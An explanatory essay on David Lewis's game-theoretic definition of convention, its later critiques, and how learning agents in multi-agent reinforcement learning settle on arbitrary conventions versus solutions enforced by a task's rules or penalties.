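# Conventions and rule-enforced solutions in coordination problems: Lewis's definition and its use in multi-agent learning

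## What is a coordination problem, and how do learning agents face one?

A coordination problem is a situation in which two or more people or other agents gain by fitting their actions together and can do so in more than one way. The standard example is choosing which side of the road to drive on, and others include choosing a meeting place, a currency or a word for something. The idea belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis used it as the basis for an account of social convention. Researchers who train artificial agents to work together have since used the idea too, because such agents often learn habits that work only with their usual partners.

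### Two drivers

Suppose Ada and Ben are driving towards each other on a narrow road. Each must keep to their own left or their own right. Each scores 1 if both choose left or both choose right, and 0 otherwise. In the table below, the first number in each cell is Ada's score and the second is Ben's.

| | Ben keeps left | Ben keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ada keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

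An equilibrium is a combination of actions from which nobody gains by deviating alone. This game has two. Both keeping right is one, because Ada's payoff would fall from 1 to 0 if she alone moved left, and the same is true for Ben. Both keeping left is the other, for the same reason.

Some games are easier to reason about because each player has a dominant action, one that is best whatever the others do. With the payoffs David Lewis gives the Prisoner's Dilemma in *Convention*, two prisoners who both confess get −8 each, and two who both stay silent get −2 each. If only one confesses, the confessor gets −1 and the other gets −10. Confessing is better whether the other prisoner stays silent (−1 rather than −2) or confesses (−8 rather than −10), so a prisoner can decide without predicting what the other will do. Ada and Ben have no dominant action, because keeping right is best if the other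 driver keeps right and worst if the other keeps left.

Both prisoners confessing is an equilibrium, but each wishes the other had stayed silent. Lewis excludes such cases by defining a coordination equilibrium as an equilibrium in which nobody would be better off if any single participant, oneself or another, had acted differently. When both drivers keep right, Ada wants to be on the right and wants Ben there too.

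For Lewis, a coordination problem is a situation where the participants' interests mostly coincide, and it must have at least two "proper" coordination equilibria, in which anyone who deviated alone would end up strictly worse off. Without that condition, a game could have several equilibria but nothing to coordinate, because two players aiming for different ones would still reach an equilibrium.

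Ada's best choice depends on what she expects Ben to do. Let *p* be her estimate of the probability that Ben will keep right. Keeping right then earns her *p* on average, and keeping left earns 1 − *p*, so she should keep right if *p* is above one half. But the table doesn't give a value for *p*. She could try to estimate it by retracing Ben's reasoning, but his choice depends on how likely he thinks she is to keep right. So she needs a belief about his belief about her, which in turn depends on what he thinks she believes about him, and so on. Lewis follows this regress in detail and finds that it can lead to a decision if it starts from an existing expectation. If Ada already expects Ben to expect her to keep right, she can infer that he will keep right and do the same. Knowing that both of them are rational and want to avoid a crash does not supply that first expectation.

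Swapping the words "left" and "right" throughout the table leaves it unchanged, so any argument from the payoffs for keeping right is equally an argument for keeping left. Verbeek (2008), in *Conventions and Moral Norms*, concludes that any choice looks arbitrary from the individual's point of view. Tossing a coin doesn't solve the problem, because if both drivers toss one, they match only half the time. And if Ben tosses a coin, Ada gets the same average score whatever she does, so she has no reason to toss one too.

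Unequal payoffs may not be enough to get players to coordinate on the better equilibrium. In one of Lewis's variants, the first equilibrium gives each player 3 and the second gives each player 1, but if one player tries for the 3 while the other tries for the 1, both lose 26. Trying for the better equilibrium is worthwhile only if a player is more than 90% confident that the other will try for it too. Real drivers solve the problem with information that is not in the payoff table, such as which side everyone drove on yesterday.

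### Different actions, different preferences

Coordinating can mean doing different things. When a telephone call between Ada and Ben drops, they will be reconnected only if one calls back while the other keeps the line free.

| | Ben calls back | Ben waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada calls back** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Ada waits** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

*Convention for One*, a philosophical note on the habits that people form with themselves, calls this a complementary coordination game and gives social dancing as another case, in which one partner steps forward as the other steps back. Lewis, who uses the telephone example, thinks the contrast with the drivers is superficial. If the options are described as "call back if and only if you made the original call" and "call back if and only if you didn't", both people do the same thing in each of the two equilibria. How the actions are described affects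 whether they look alike, but not whether they form an equilibrium.

The participants also do not need to prefer the same outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives an example where two people want to have dinner together, but one prefers Luigi's restaurant and the other prefers Fabio's.

| | Ben goes to Luigi's | Ben goes to Fabio's |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada goes to Luigi's** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
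| **Ada goes to Fabio's** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Meeting at either restaurant is still a coordination equilibrium. Ben would rather be at Fabio's, but if they are both at Luigi's he would lose by leaving and would lose if Ada left. What the conflict adds is a quarrel over which equilibrium to have, and chance settles it badly. There is a third equilibrium, in which Ada goes to Luigi's with probability 2/3 and Ben with probability 1/3. Against Ben's mixture, Luigi's is worth 1/3 × 2 to Ada and Fabio's is worth 2/3 × 1, which are equal, so she has nothing to gain by changing, and Ben's position mirrors hers. They then meet only four times in nine and average 2/3 each, less than the 1 that even the less favoured diner gets when they do meet. A single coin toss that both can see does much better. If heads means Luigi's and tails means Fabio's, they always meet and average 3/2 each. (They do have to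 agree on what heads means, which is another coordination problem.)

### The smallest signalling game

When people use language, one party usually knows something the other doesn't. Lewis devised a game to model this. Its smallest version has two states of the world (1 and 2), two signals (*a* and *b*) and two acts (1 and 2). The sender sees the state, which is chosen at random, and sends one of the signals. The receiver sees only the signal and picks an act. Both score 1 if the act's number matches the state's, and 0 otherwise.

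The signals mean nothing to begin with. A sender's strategy assigns a signal to each state, which can be done in four ways, and a receiver's strategy assigns an act to each signal, again in four ways. Of the sixteen combinations, exactly two get the act right every time:

| | In state 1 the sender sends | In state 2 the sender sends | On *a* the receiver does | On *b* the receiver does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
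| **First code** | *a* | *b* | act 1 | act 2 |
| **Second code** | *b* | *a* | act 2 | act 1 |

The two codes are equally good, but a sender using one and a receiver using the other get every case wrong. The other twelve combinations are right half the time if the two states are equally likely, because the sender ignores the state, the receiver ignores the signal, or both. When both do so, the result is also an equilibrium, called a "pooling" equilibrium, because neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Skyrms (2008), in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*, calls the meaning of the signals "purely conventional", since it depends entirely on which equilibrium the players have reached.

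### How agents learn to coordinate

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the *agent*, by trial and error. At each step the agent faces some situation, the *state*, takes an *action* and receives a number, the *reward*. Its *policy* is its rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward the agent can expect.

One widely used method is Q-learning, which Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, sets out along with its many descendants. The agent keeps an estimate, Q, of how much each action is worth, and after every try it moves the estimate for the action it took part of the way towards what it actually got. In a game that lasts a single step, the update is

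Q(action) ← Q(action) + α × [reward − Q(action)]

where α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves.

Suppose Ada and Ben are two such learners in the driving game, with α = 1/2 and every estimate starting at 0. Each takes the action with the higher estimate and breaks ties at random. While they choose different sides, the reward is 0 and their estimates stay at 0. Eventually they match by chance, say on the right. Both raise their estimate for "right" to 1/2 while "left" stays at 0, so both keep right on the next round too, and the estimate rises to 3/4, then 7/8, and on towards 1. The first match therefore determines which side they use from then on. If it had been on the left, they would have kept left and earned the same reward.

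A *training run* is one such complete course of learning. The *random seed* is the number that starts the computer's random number generator and so determines all the coin tosses in the run. Real agents use neural networks and explore far more than Ada and Ben do, but their training also involves chance, so the same program can produce different policies from different seeds. In *self-play*, agents train or play only with copies of themselves or with the partners they trained with. Ada and Ben learned this way, and neither met a driver with the opposite habit.

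*PopGen* (2026) describes a case almost as simple as Ada and Ben's, in which agents must meet at one of four landmarks. It reports five self-play runs, each of which trained four policies from different seeds. Every policy committed to a single landmark, but different seeds could settle on different ones. The four policies in a run chose 2.8 different landmarks on average, and in one run all four chose the west. *PopGen* treats this overlap as a failure to produce variety. It is also close to chance, since four independent random picks would cover 2.7 landmarks on average. The agents' choice of landmark looks very much like Ada and Ben's choice of side.

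Most tasks of interest last many steps, and their participants see different things. Researchers usually model a cooperative task as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), a game in which the agents share one reward and each sees only part of the state. Its solution is a *joint policy*, a set of policies, one per agent, in which each agent acts only on the history of its own observations and actions. The signalling game is an example, because the sender observes the state, the receiver observes only the signal, and they share the score.

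An optimal joint policy is one that no other joint policy beats, so there can be more than one. The signalling game has two, and longer tasks can have many more. By Amato's formula, an agent with two actions and two possible observations has 128 deterministic policies in a three-step task and over two billion in a five-step task. Most of them are bad, but there may be many good ones that are incompatible with each other.

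Players do not face this difficulty in chess or two-player poker. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Hanabi Challenge* that in a two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, a player can follow any equilibrium and lose nothing if the opponent follows a different one. They proposed the cooperative card game Hanabi as a test for learning agents partly because its players have no such guarantee.

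### The rules of Hanabi

Two to five players share a deck of 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. Players hold five cards each, or four when there are four or five players, and they can see everyone's hand except their own. Together they try to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. To give a hint, the player uses one of the group's eight hint tokens, names a colour or rank, and points out every matching card in one partner's hand. Discarding a card or completing a stack recovers a token. If someone plays a card that doesn't come next on its stack, the group loses that card and one of its three lives. The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the group loses its third life, or one round after someone draws the last card. The group scores a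 point for each card on the stacks, up to 25, but scores nothing if it has lost all three lives.

Hints in Hanabi are scarce by design. Bard and colleagues calculate that a group can give at most 29 in a game, too few to tell players both the colour and the rank of all 25 cards they need to play. Good players therefore read more into a hint than it states, and a partner has to read it in the same way. Hanabi also has its own version of the pooling equilibrium, in which nobody gives informative hints and nobody pays attention to hints. Bard and colleagues also write that "Good strategies are not unique". Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI*, use the game to separate the information that the rules guarantee from whatever partners add to it.

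That separation is easy in the driving game, where a table of four cells describes the whole task, but harder when only the behaviour of trained agents is available. In *Emergent Road Rules In Multi-Agent Driving Environments* (2020), simulated agents trained only to reach their destinations quickly without colliding learned to follow lanes and use traffic lights. Orderly driving combines a habit that makes traffic safer and faster for anyone, keeping to one side, with an arbitrary choice between left and right. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), driving agents from five different seeds did about as well with one another as with copies of themselves. The roads may have left them no real choice, or training may have led every seed to the same one of several workable habits.

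In practice, people have little trouble telling the skills a task requires from the conventions of a particular team. *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Shih, Sawhney and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of basketball players, who can dribble and shoot on any new team but have to learn its hand signals afresh. When two trained agents coordinate, nobody can say in advance which of their habits were the only ones the task allowed and which were among several that would have worked.

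## What did David Lewis mean by a convention?

Lewis came to the subject through a puzzle about language. Most people accept that words have their meanings by convention, since "big" could just as well have meant small. The philosopher W. V. Quine doubted that this explained anything, because the clear cases of convention are agreements, and nobody ever agreed to speak English. The first speakers couldn't have agreed on a language, because they would have needed one to reach the agreement. As Lewis tells it, Quine and his ally Morton White concluded that the conventions of language were a myth and that people merely use words in regular ways.

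Lewis set out to describe how conventions can exist without agreement. In the eighteenth century, David Hume gave the example of two men rowing a boat, who fall into rhythm without promising to, because each does best by keeping time with the other. Hume thought that property, money and language arose in much the same way. Lewis also drew on the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people coordinate when they can't talk. In an experiment described in the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on convention, Schelling asked people when and where they would go to meet a friend in New York on a given day if they couldn't arrange it beforehand. Most chose noon at Grand Central Station. Schelling called an option that stands out in this way a focal point, and Lewis called it salient.

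### The definition of 1969

Lewis reached his definition in stages, which Egré and Roy (2012), in *Les conventions sans la connaissance commune ?*, set side by side. On page 42 of *Convention* there are three conditions: everyone conforms to the regularity, everyone expects the others to, and everyone prefers to conform if the others do. Page 58 adds that all this must be common knowledge, which means roughly that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The version that most later writers discuss is on page 76. It concerns a regularity R in the way members of a population act in some recurring situation. R is a convention if and only if these five conditions hold whenever the situation arises, and it is common knowledge that they do:

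1. All members of the population follow R.
2. Each of them expects the rest to follow it.
3. Their preferences about the possible combinations of actions are roughly alike.
4. Provided that at least all but one conform to R, everyone prefers that everyone should.
5. There is another possible regularity, R′, which nobody could follow at the same time as R. Provided that at least all but one conformed to R′, everyone would prefer that everyone should.

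Drivers in the United States keep right, so driving on the right there satisfies condition 1. The condition excludes customs that people rarely follow. Margaret Gilbert, a philosopher who has written at length against Lewis, suggests that a circle of friends could have a convention of sending thank-you notes after dinner parties even though hardly anyone still sends them. Lewis has to deny this. He also has to deny that two drivers have a convention when they pass safely at one bend by both keeping right, since they might both go left at the next.

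American drivers also expect oncoming cars to keep right (condition 2). People who act alike without thinking about each other do not have a convention in Lewis's sense. The two Q-learners in the driving game seem to meet condition 1 but fail condition 2, because each learns to estimate the reward for keeping right but does not predict what the other driver will do.

Drivers' interests largely coincide because they all want to avoid a crash. Condition 3 allows some disagreement. In one of Lewis's meeting-place examples, two people's payoffs differ by at most 0.5 for any one outcome, while payoffs for different outcomes differ by as much as 1.5. But suppose that dining together at Luigi's is worth 10 to Ada and 1 to Ben, dining together at Fabio's is worth 1 to Ada and 10 to Ben, and dining apart is worth nothing to either. Both would still rather meet than not, so conditions 4 and 5 would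 hold. However, their interests would differ too much to satisfy condition 3, though Lewis sets no exact limit.

If every driver but one keeps right, everyone, including that driver, wants the last one to keep right too. Lewis's condition 4 requires this preference. It is stronger than the earlier version on page 42, which only required people to want to conform *themselves*. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, prisoners who always confess, and expect each other to, meet the earlier condition but not this one, since each wants the other to stay silent. In effect, Lewis now requires a coordination equilibrium rather than just an equilibrium.

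Condition 5 holds because keeping left would have worked. If nearly everyone in America kept left, every driver would want the rest to do so too. Nobody can keep left and right at once, as the condition requires. Without that requirement, "keep right with your headlights on" would count as an alternative to "keep right".

It is harder to see what common knowledge adds. Imagine a town where every driver keeps right only to match the others, but believes that the others do it out of religious duty and would keep right even if everyone else kept left. The five conditions hold, but the drivers don't know this because each is wrong about why the others keep right. By Lewis's definition the town has no convention, although an observer by the roadside could not tell it from a town that had one.

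### Where the arbitrariness comes from

Without condition 5, the definition would no longer separate conventions from other things that people do together. Suppose that when a telephone call drops, the custom is for the original caller to call back, but the person who received the call is in a hotel room whose telephone can't dial out. Callers still call back and guests still wait, everyone expects this, their interests coincide, and nobody wants anyone to do otherwise. This may all be common knowledge too. The only change is that the guest can't restore the connection by calling back, so one cell in the payoff table goes from 1, 1 to 0, 0. The custom is no longer a convention because no alternative to it would work.

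The callers' behaviour looks the same before and after the change. To tell whether they are following a convention, we have to know what would have happened if they had done something else, and that depends on how the telephones work.

Quine, who wrote the foreword to Lewis's book in spite of his doubts, called "a certain indifference" the keynote of conventionality. Condition 5 is more permissive than that phrase suggests. The alternative doesn't have to be as good as the actual regularity, and people don't have to be indifferent between them. If one meeting place is worth 1.5 to each person and another is worth 1, going to the better one can still be a convention, because each would go to the worse one if the other did. What makes the regularity arbitrary is that a rival could have held its place in the same way. (Philosophers have since argued over whether such a rival is really necessary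 and whether arbitrariness has degrees.)

Taken literally, the definition on page 76 allows no exceptions, so one drunk driver on the wrong side of the road would end the convention for everybody. Lewis saw this and gave a version two pages later that allows for exceptions, as Smit (2016) points out in *An alternative to the Lewisian view of conventions*. Smit, like most commentators, still works mainly with the strict version.

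### The change of 1975

Lewis wanted a theory of language, but his 1969 definition turned out not to fit ordinary talk. It suits signals that call for action. When the sexton of a Boston church hung one lantern or two to tell Paul Revere whether the British were coming by land or by sea, Revere had something to do in each case. Most remarks don't call for action. Someone who hears that it rained in Lisbon yesterday will probably just believe it, and believing is not an action that people choose because they prefer its outcome.

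In "Languages and Language" (1975), Lewis extended the analysis to regularities of belief as well as action, and added the condition that expecting others to conform must give each person a good reason to conform too. That reason can be practical, as it is for a driver who wants to stay alive, or it can be a reason to believe something. For example, if Ben expects Ada to speak truthfully in English, then her saying that it rained is evidence that it did.

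Accounts of the change differ slightly. The encyclopedia entry on convention presents the new condition as a replacement for the old condition 4. But a separate article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which restates the conditions for language, lists the reason-giving condition third and the preference for general conformity fourth. That matches Lewis's own list of six, which keeps the preference for general conformity alongside the new condition. Having roughly similar preferences is no longer a separate condition. The conditions on conformity, expectation, an alternative and common knowledge remain.

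In the new theory, a population speaks a language when it has a convention of truthfulness and trust in that language. To be truthful is to try to say only what is true in the language, and to be trusting is to believe what others say in it. Critics including Wayne Davis and Bernard Williams doubted that this regularity sustains itself. Other people's truthfulness gives Ada a reason to be truthful only if she wants them to believe the truth, and sometimes she would rather deceive them. Lying is an ordinary part of conversation, whereas nearly every driver wants to avoid a collision. The objection seriously weakens the theory of language, but it does much less to undermine the definition of convention, which could be right even if truthfulness were a poor example of one.

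### How a convention starts and lasts

A population can reach its first solution by chance, by agreement or because one option is salient. For example, two drivers may just happen to pick the same side of the road.

Agreement solves coordination problems by creating expectations. When Ada and Ben arrange to meet tomorrow, each learns where the other intends to go, sees the other learn the same, and so on for another step or two. Neither has to promise anything. Lewis says a strong enough promise would get rid of the coordination problem rather than solve it. If Ada publicly swears to drive on the right and would rather crash than break her word, driving on the right becomes her dominant action and Ben has to go along.

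The salient option need not be good, and could even stand out for being the worst. People only have to notice it and expect each other to notice it. Lewis suggests that people might pick the salient option as a last resort, or expect others to do so, or expect others to expect it. If enough of these expectations are in place, Ada has a good reason to go to Grand Central because Ben will probably be there, even if nobody would really have chosen it as a last resort.

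After people first succeed in coordinating, they can use precedent to do so again. Lewis treats precedent as a kind of salience, in which a solution stands out because it worked before. Even a fictional precedent can work. If Ada has told Ben a story about two people who lost each other on the subway and met again at Charles Street, and the same thing then happens to them, both may go to Charles Street, whether or not the story was true. When there are many precedents, people don't need to know the same ones. A driver who has seen thousands of American cars keep right can infer that an oncoming driver has seen much the same, even if the two have never seen the same car. When both keep right, they add another precedent for other drivers to follow.

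Gilbert (1989) argued that salience cannot supply a reason to act. The fact that Grand Central stands out gives Ada no reason to go there unless she can assume that Ben will go to whichever place stands out. Brian Skyrms similarly asked how it could ever become common knowledge that people will choose the salient option. They seem to be right that rationality alone doesn't give people a reason to choose it. Lewis relies on people's psychological tendency to notice the same things and count on each other to do so, and Schelling's subjects are evidence that they often do. Salience would not help agents that lack this tendency.

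Skyrms also offered a way to do without it, using a model from evolutionary biology called replicator dynamics. In this model a strategy spreads in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population's average. Let *x* be the share of drivers who keep right, with drivers meeting at random. Keeping right then pays *x* on average and keeping left pays 1 − *x*, so the population as a whole averages *x*² + (1 − *x*)². The share keeping right changes at the rate

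*x* × [*x* − *x*² − (1 − *x*)²] = *x*(1 − *x*)(2*x* − 1)

which is positive if *x* is above one half and negative if it is below. A population that starts with 51% keeping right ends up with everybody on the right, and one that starts with 49% ends up on the left. Nobody in the model notices anything or expects anything. Skyrms, who applied it to signalling games, concluded that which signalling system wins is "a matter of chance, not of salience".

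The economist Robert Sugden replied that such models assume something like the salience they are meant to replace. Suppose Ada's partner has chosen the first of two options in every round so far. She could conclude that he will always choose it, or that he will choose it until Thursday and then switch. His past choices fit both patterns equally well. People who learn from experience can coordinate only if they project the same patterns forward, and agreeing on which patterns to project is another coordination problem.

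Lewis had noticed this himself. Suppose that yesterday Ada telephoned Ben, they were cut off, and Ada called back. Today Ben telephones Ada and they are cut off again. Ada should dial if the precedent was "Ada calls back", but wait if it was "the original caller calls back". Lewis thought that any precedent could be read in countless ways, and that precedents are useful only because people mostly notice the same few. Several past cases may show which rule to follow when one case can't, for example if Ben has sometimes been the original caller and called back each time. This difficulty doesn't arise in the replicator model, because whoever writes the model decides beforehand that "keep right" is one strategy and that keeping right today is the same as keeping right yesterday.

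How much of this reasoning people do is partly an empirical question. The encyclopedia's entry on convention reports experiments by Justin Bruner and colleagues (2018) in which people playing small signalling games behaved much as replicator dynamics predicts. It also reports work by Robert Hawkins and colleagues (2023), who model speakers as reasoning about their listeners. Their model accounts for conventions that people tailor to particular partners, which are hard to explain with simpler models. Simple learning may therefore be enough in some games but not in others. As the entry also notes, this is not evidence against Lewis's account of what a convention *is*, because the dispute is about how people come to have one.

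### Is common knowledge needed?

Read as an endless list of things that everybody knows about what everybody knows, common knowledge looks like an absurd thing to require of motorists. Lewis's own account of it is more modest. He starts from a "basis", some state of affairs *p* that supports a further conclusion *q*. In the driving case, *p* is that Americans have kept right until now, and *q* is that they will tend to keep right from now on. For *q* to be common knowledge, three things must be true:

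- Everyone has reason to believe *p*.
- Anyone with reason to believe *p* thereby has reason to believe that everyone has reason to believe *p*.
- Anyone with reason to believe *p* thereby has reason to believe *q*.

Egré and Roy show how the higher levels follow. Write A(*p*) for "Ada has reason to believe *p*" and B(*p*) for the same about Ben. The first two conditions give A(*p*) and then A(B(*p*)). Suppose Ada also has reason to think that Ben draws conclusions as she does, so that B(*p*) would lead him to B(*q*). Then A(B(*q*)) follows, meaning that she has reason to believe that he has reason to believe that drivers will keep right. To reach A(B(A(*q*))), Ada needs reason to think that Ben makes the same assumption about her, and every further level needs another assumption of this kind. Getting from these reasons to actual beliefs takes further assumptions about how rational people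 are and how rational they take each other to be. Lewis says that the process stops when the assumptions run out, and that people rarely have expectations beyond about the fourth order. The infinite list describes what ideal reasoners could work out from the basis.

Scholars disagree about how much this differs from the definition game theorists now use. Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden think Lewis had a radically different idea. Peter Vanderschraaf and Giacomo Sillari downplay the difference, and Egré and Roy agree with them because Lewis accepted the infinite version for ideal agents.

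A convention may not need even the modest version. Ken Binmore and Richard Moore both argue against the condition. One reason for doubt is that a new practice in a large society has to spread before everyone knows about it, let alone knows that everyone else does. Skyrms pointed to bacteria, which maintain working signalling systems without knowing anything. Smit describes a driver who believes he drives on the left for religious reasons but would switch sides if driving on the left stopped protecting him from head-on collisions. It would be odd to say he isn't taking part in the convention merely because he misunderstands his own motives.

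A theorem that Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger published in 1995 seems to support the doubters. In any two-player game, if each player knows what the other will do and chooses the best response, their actions form an equilibrium, even without common knowledge. In the driving game, only one player needs to be right. If Ben correctly foresees that Ada will keep right and responds sensibly, they match, even if Ada chose for confused reasons. But the theorem assumes that each player knows the other's action, which Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein call a very strong assumption. Egré and Roy add that people usually don't know what the other person will do when they have to choose.

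The general theorem, which covers three or more players, again relies on common knowledge. It assumes that the players began with the same beliefs before receiving any private information, that each knows everyone's payoffs and knows that everyone is rational, and that their predictions about one another are common knowledge. Under these conditions the predictions form an equilibrium, but the players may still fail to coordinate. If Ada and Ben each give the other a 50% chance of keeping right, their predictions are in equilibrium, yet they may crash. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since players can also reach an equilibrium by accident.

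Egré and Roy are still reluctant to drop common knowledge, because Skyrms's models leave out the role of beliefs about others' beliefs. In creatures that have them, such beliefs might make coordination more reliable than blind repetition does. This seems a fair reason to include common knowledge in the explanation of many human conventions, but a weaker reason to keep it in the definition. A regularity can persist, and have a workable alternative, among agents who have no beliefs about each other.

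### Must a convention solve a coordination problem?

Sugden's best-known counterexample comes from a game called Hawk-Dove. Two people want the same object, which is worth 2 to each of them. Each can fight for it (Hawk) or be ready to share or give way (Dove). In this illustrative version, a fight harms each of them more than the object would benefit them.

| | Ben plays Dove | Ben plays Hawk |
|---|---|---|
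| **Ada plays Dove** | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **Ada plays Hawk** | 2, 0 | −1, −1 |

Suppose everyone follows the rule "fight if you already have the object, and give way if you don't". The possessor gets 2, and would get only 1 by offering to share. The challenger gets 0, and would get −1 by fighting. Neither gains by breaking the rule alone, so the rule is an equilibrium. If Ada is the possessor half the time, she averages 1. Fighting every time, or never fighting, would lower her average to 1/2.

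The opposite rule, under which the possessor always hands the object over, is also an equilibrium with the same average payoff. Respect for possession therefore seems to be a convention in the ordinary sense, since it sustains itself and could have been otherwise. It still fails Lewis's condition 4, because Ada follows the rule but would prefer that Ben did not. If he always played Dove instead, she would get 2 as possessor and 1 as challenger, an average of 3/2.

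Sugden made the same point about reciprocal favours. Two academics exchange houses every summer, and each would find it easier to leave the other's house in a mess. They can sustain good behaviour if each looks after the other's house as long as the other does the same, and retaliates for a while if the other doesn't. Yet each would always prefer the other to be careful, even when the rule is to retaliate.

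Davis offered a different sort of counterexample, arguing that people follow fashions in dress although they don't usually care what anyone else is wearing. This seems less convincing than the possession rule. One of Lewis's own examples is a party where any guest dressed differently from all the others would be embarrassed, and at least some fashions work like that. Other fashions may be conventions in another sense of the word. Lewis accepted that his analysis did not cover every genuine use of "convention", and Smit, whose alternative theory is also meant mainly for language, suspects that fashion and language are different kinds of thing. The possession rule is harder to dismiss in this way, because Hume's account of property was one of Lewis's models.

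Two revisions to Lewis's definition would count the possession rule as a convention. Sugden defines a convention as a system of evolutionarily stable strategies, meaning strategies that a few deviants cannot displace once nearly everyone has adopted them. The possession rule meets this definition because, in a population that follows it, the majority receives an average payoff of about 1, while newcomers who always fight average about 1/2 and those who follow the opposite rule average about 0.

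Vanderschraaf, like Skyrms, treats a convention as a correlated equilibrium, a concept due to Aumann. Here the players base their actions on something they can all observe, and nobody gains by departing from what it tells them to do. The coin toss that decided between Luigi's and Fabio's worked like this, and so does a traffic light. In Hawk-Dove the signal is possession. If Ada and Ben had no signal and each fought with probability 1/2, neither could gain by changing, but they would average only 1/2 each, half of what the possession rule gives them. (Skyrms later described "quasi-conventions", in which people would accept the signalling scheme beforehand but might want to disobey once they had seen their own instruction. Such arrangements are naturally less stable.)

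According to the encyclopedia's entry on convention, both repairs amount in practice to little more than deleting condition 4, and Vanderschraaf argues that the result is closer to Hume's view. Condition 4 excluded the case of two prisoners who both confess. Without it, only the requirement that there be an alternative can exclude that case, because a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma has no other equilibrium. That requirement also needs rewording, since Lewis's condition 5 describes the alternative regularity in terms of the same preference for general conformity. The alternative now has to be another equilibrium of the same game, so it matters more which equilibria the game's rules allow.

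## When is a solution enforced by rules instead?

A convention needs an alternative that people could have followed instead. A rule can remove that alternative, but many rules leave it in place. Saying that rules enforce a behaviour may mean any of four things. The task may leave only one workable action. Other people or an authority may punish anyone who acts differently. The rules may define the activity itself, as the rules of chess do. Or a designer may have built the behaviour into the agents before they met. An observer would see uniform behaviour in all four cases, but a different behaviour could have taken its place in only some of them.

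### When only one action works

The hotel guest can't choose who calls back, because the telephone can't dial out. The equipment removes the option, so nobody punishes the guest for trying. Lewis has a similar example from language. No humanly possible language relies on ultrasonic whistles, so it is not a convention that Welsh speakers do without them. Speaking Welsh is still a convention, because other languages are possible. A single practice can therefore be conventional in some respects and not in others. Lewis thought that nobody yet knew exactly which features of language were conventional, and noted that Noam Chomsky and his school had argued that fewer were than people might expect.

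Payoffs can have the same effect as equipment. The two prisoners are free to stay silent, but confessing is better for each whatever the other does. Two strangers would both confess, and so would two old accomplices who cared only about their own sentences. Such behaviour is a *rule-enforced solution*, meaning that the task's rules and payoffs would produce it in any competent partners, whatever their shared history. Driving on the right doesn't fit this definition, because two excellent drivers, one from Boston and one from London, would collide if each kept to their usual side.

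### How large is the fine?

*A Review of Norms and Normative Multiagent Systems* (2014) distinguishes two ways of enforcing a norm among software agents: a controller can block the forbidden actions, or the agents can face rewards and penalties. Blocking an action removes its row or column from the payoff table. A penalty, such as a legal penalty for driving on the left, leaves the action possible but lowers its payoff, so its effect depends on how large it is.

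Suppose the police fine anyone who drives on the left, and the fine costs a driver *f*. The driving game becomes:

| | Ben keeps left | Ben keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada keeps left** | 1 − *f*, 1 − *f* | −*f*, 0 |
| **Ada keeps right** | 0, −*f* | 1, 1 |

Let *f* be 0.5. If both keep left, each gets 0.5. Ada would get 0 if she alone moved to the right, and −0.5 if only Ben did. Everyone keeping left is therefore still a coordination equilibrium, though a worse one than everyone keeping right, so driving on the right remains a convention, backed by law.

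Now let *f* be 1.5. If both keep left, each gets −0.5, and Ada can raise her score to 0 by moving to the right alone. If Ben keeps right, she gets 1 on the right and −1.5 on the left. Keeping right is now better for her whatever Ben does. Keeping left is no longer an alternative in Lewis's sense, because if all but one of the drivers kept left, the last one would not want to join them. The change comes at *f* = 1, where the fine equals what a driver gains by passing safely.

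A smaller fine can change which convention a population reaches, but the result is still a convention. With no fine, Ada should keep right if she thinks Ben will do so with probability above one half. A fine of *f* lowers this threshold to (1 − *f*)/2, which is one quarter when *f* is 0.5. In the replicator model, where strategies spread according to their payoffs, the same threshold determines which side a population ends up on. A population with 30% keeping right would drift to the left with no fine and to the right with a fine of 0.5.

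Lewis notes that the highway patrol gives American drivers a second reason to keep right, one that doesn't depend on what other drivers do. He says this makes no important difference, because he would drive on the left if he expected everyone else to, with or without the patrol. He considers punishments superfluous when they agree with the convention and outweighed when they go against it, and he says the same of other things that favour one side, such as cars with the steering wheel on the left. Guala agrees in *The Normativity of Lewis Conventions*, writing that Italian drivers would switch sides if everyone else did, "regardless of the law".

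Both are claims about the size of the penalty, and they are very plausible when the alternative to a fine is a head-on collision. Lewis extends the point to money, where refusing legal tender makes a debt legally unenforceable. Its plausibility there depends more on the details, since a shopkeeper who faces prison for accepting foreign notes may refuse them even if every customer offers them. Amadae (2011), in *Normativity and Instrumentalism in David Lewis' Convention*, takes Lewis to hold that sanctions cannot produce a convention, since people may comply regardless of what others do. That reasoning holds for the fine of 1.5 but not for the fine of 0.5.

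The example also assumes that the police would keep fining drivers on the left even if everyone drove there. Penalties that people impose on each other often work differently, because they fall on whoever departs from common practice. Suppose that drivers shout at, report or refuse to help anyone on the minority side, and that this lowers the offender's payoff by 1.5. A lone driver on the opposite side from everyone else then gets −1.5, whether the others keep left or right. Both regularities are therefore equilibria, and a heavier penalty of this kind makes each more secure instead of eliminating one of them.

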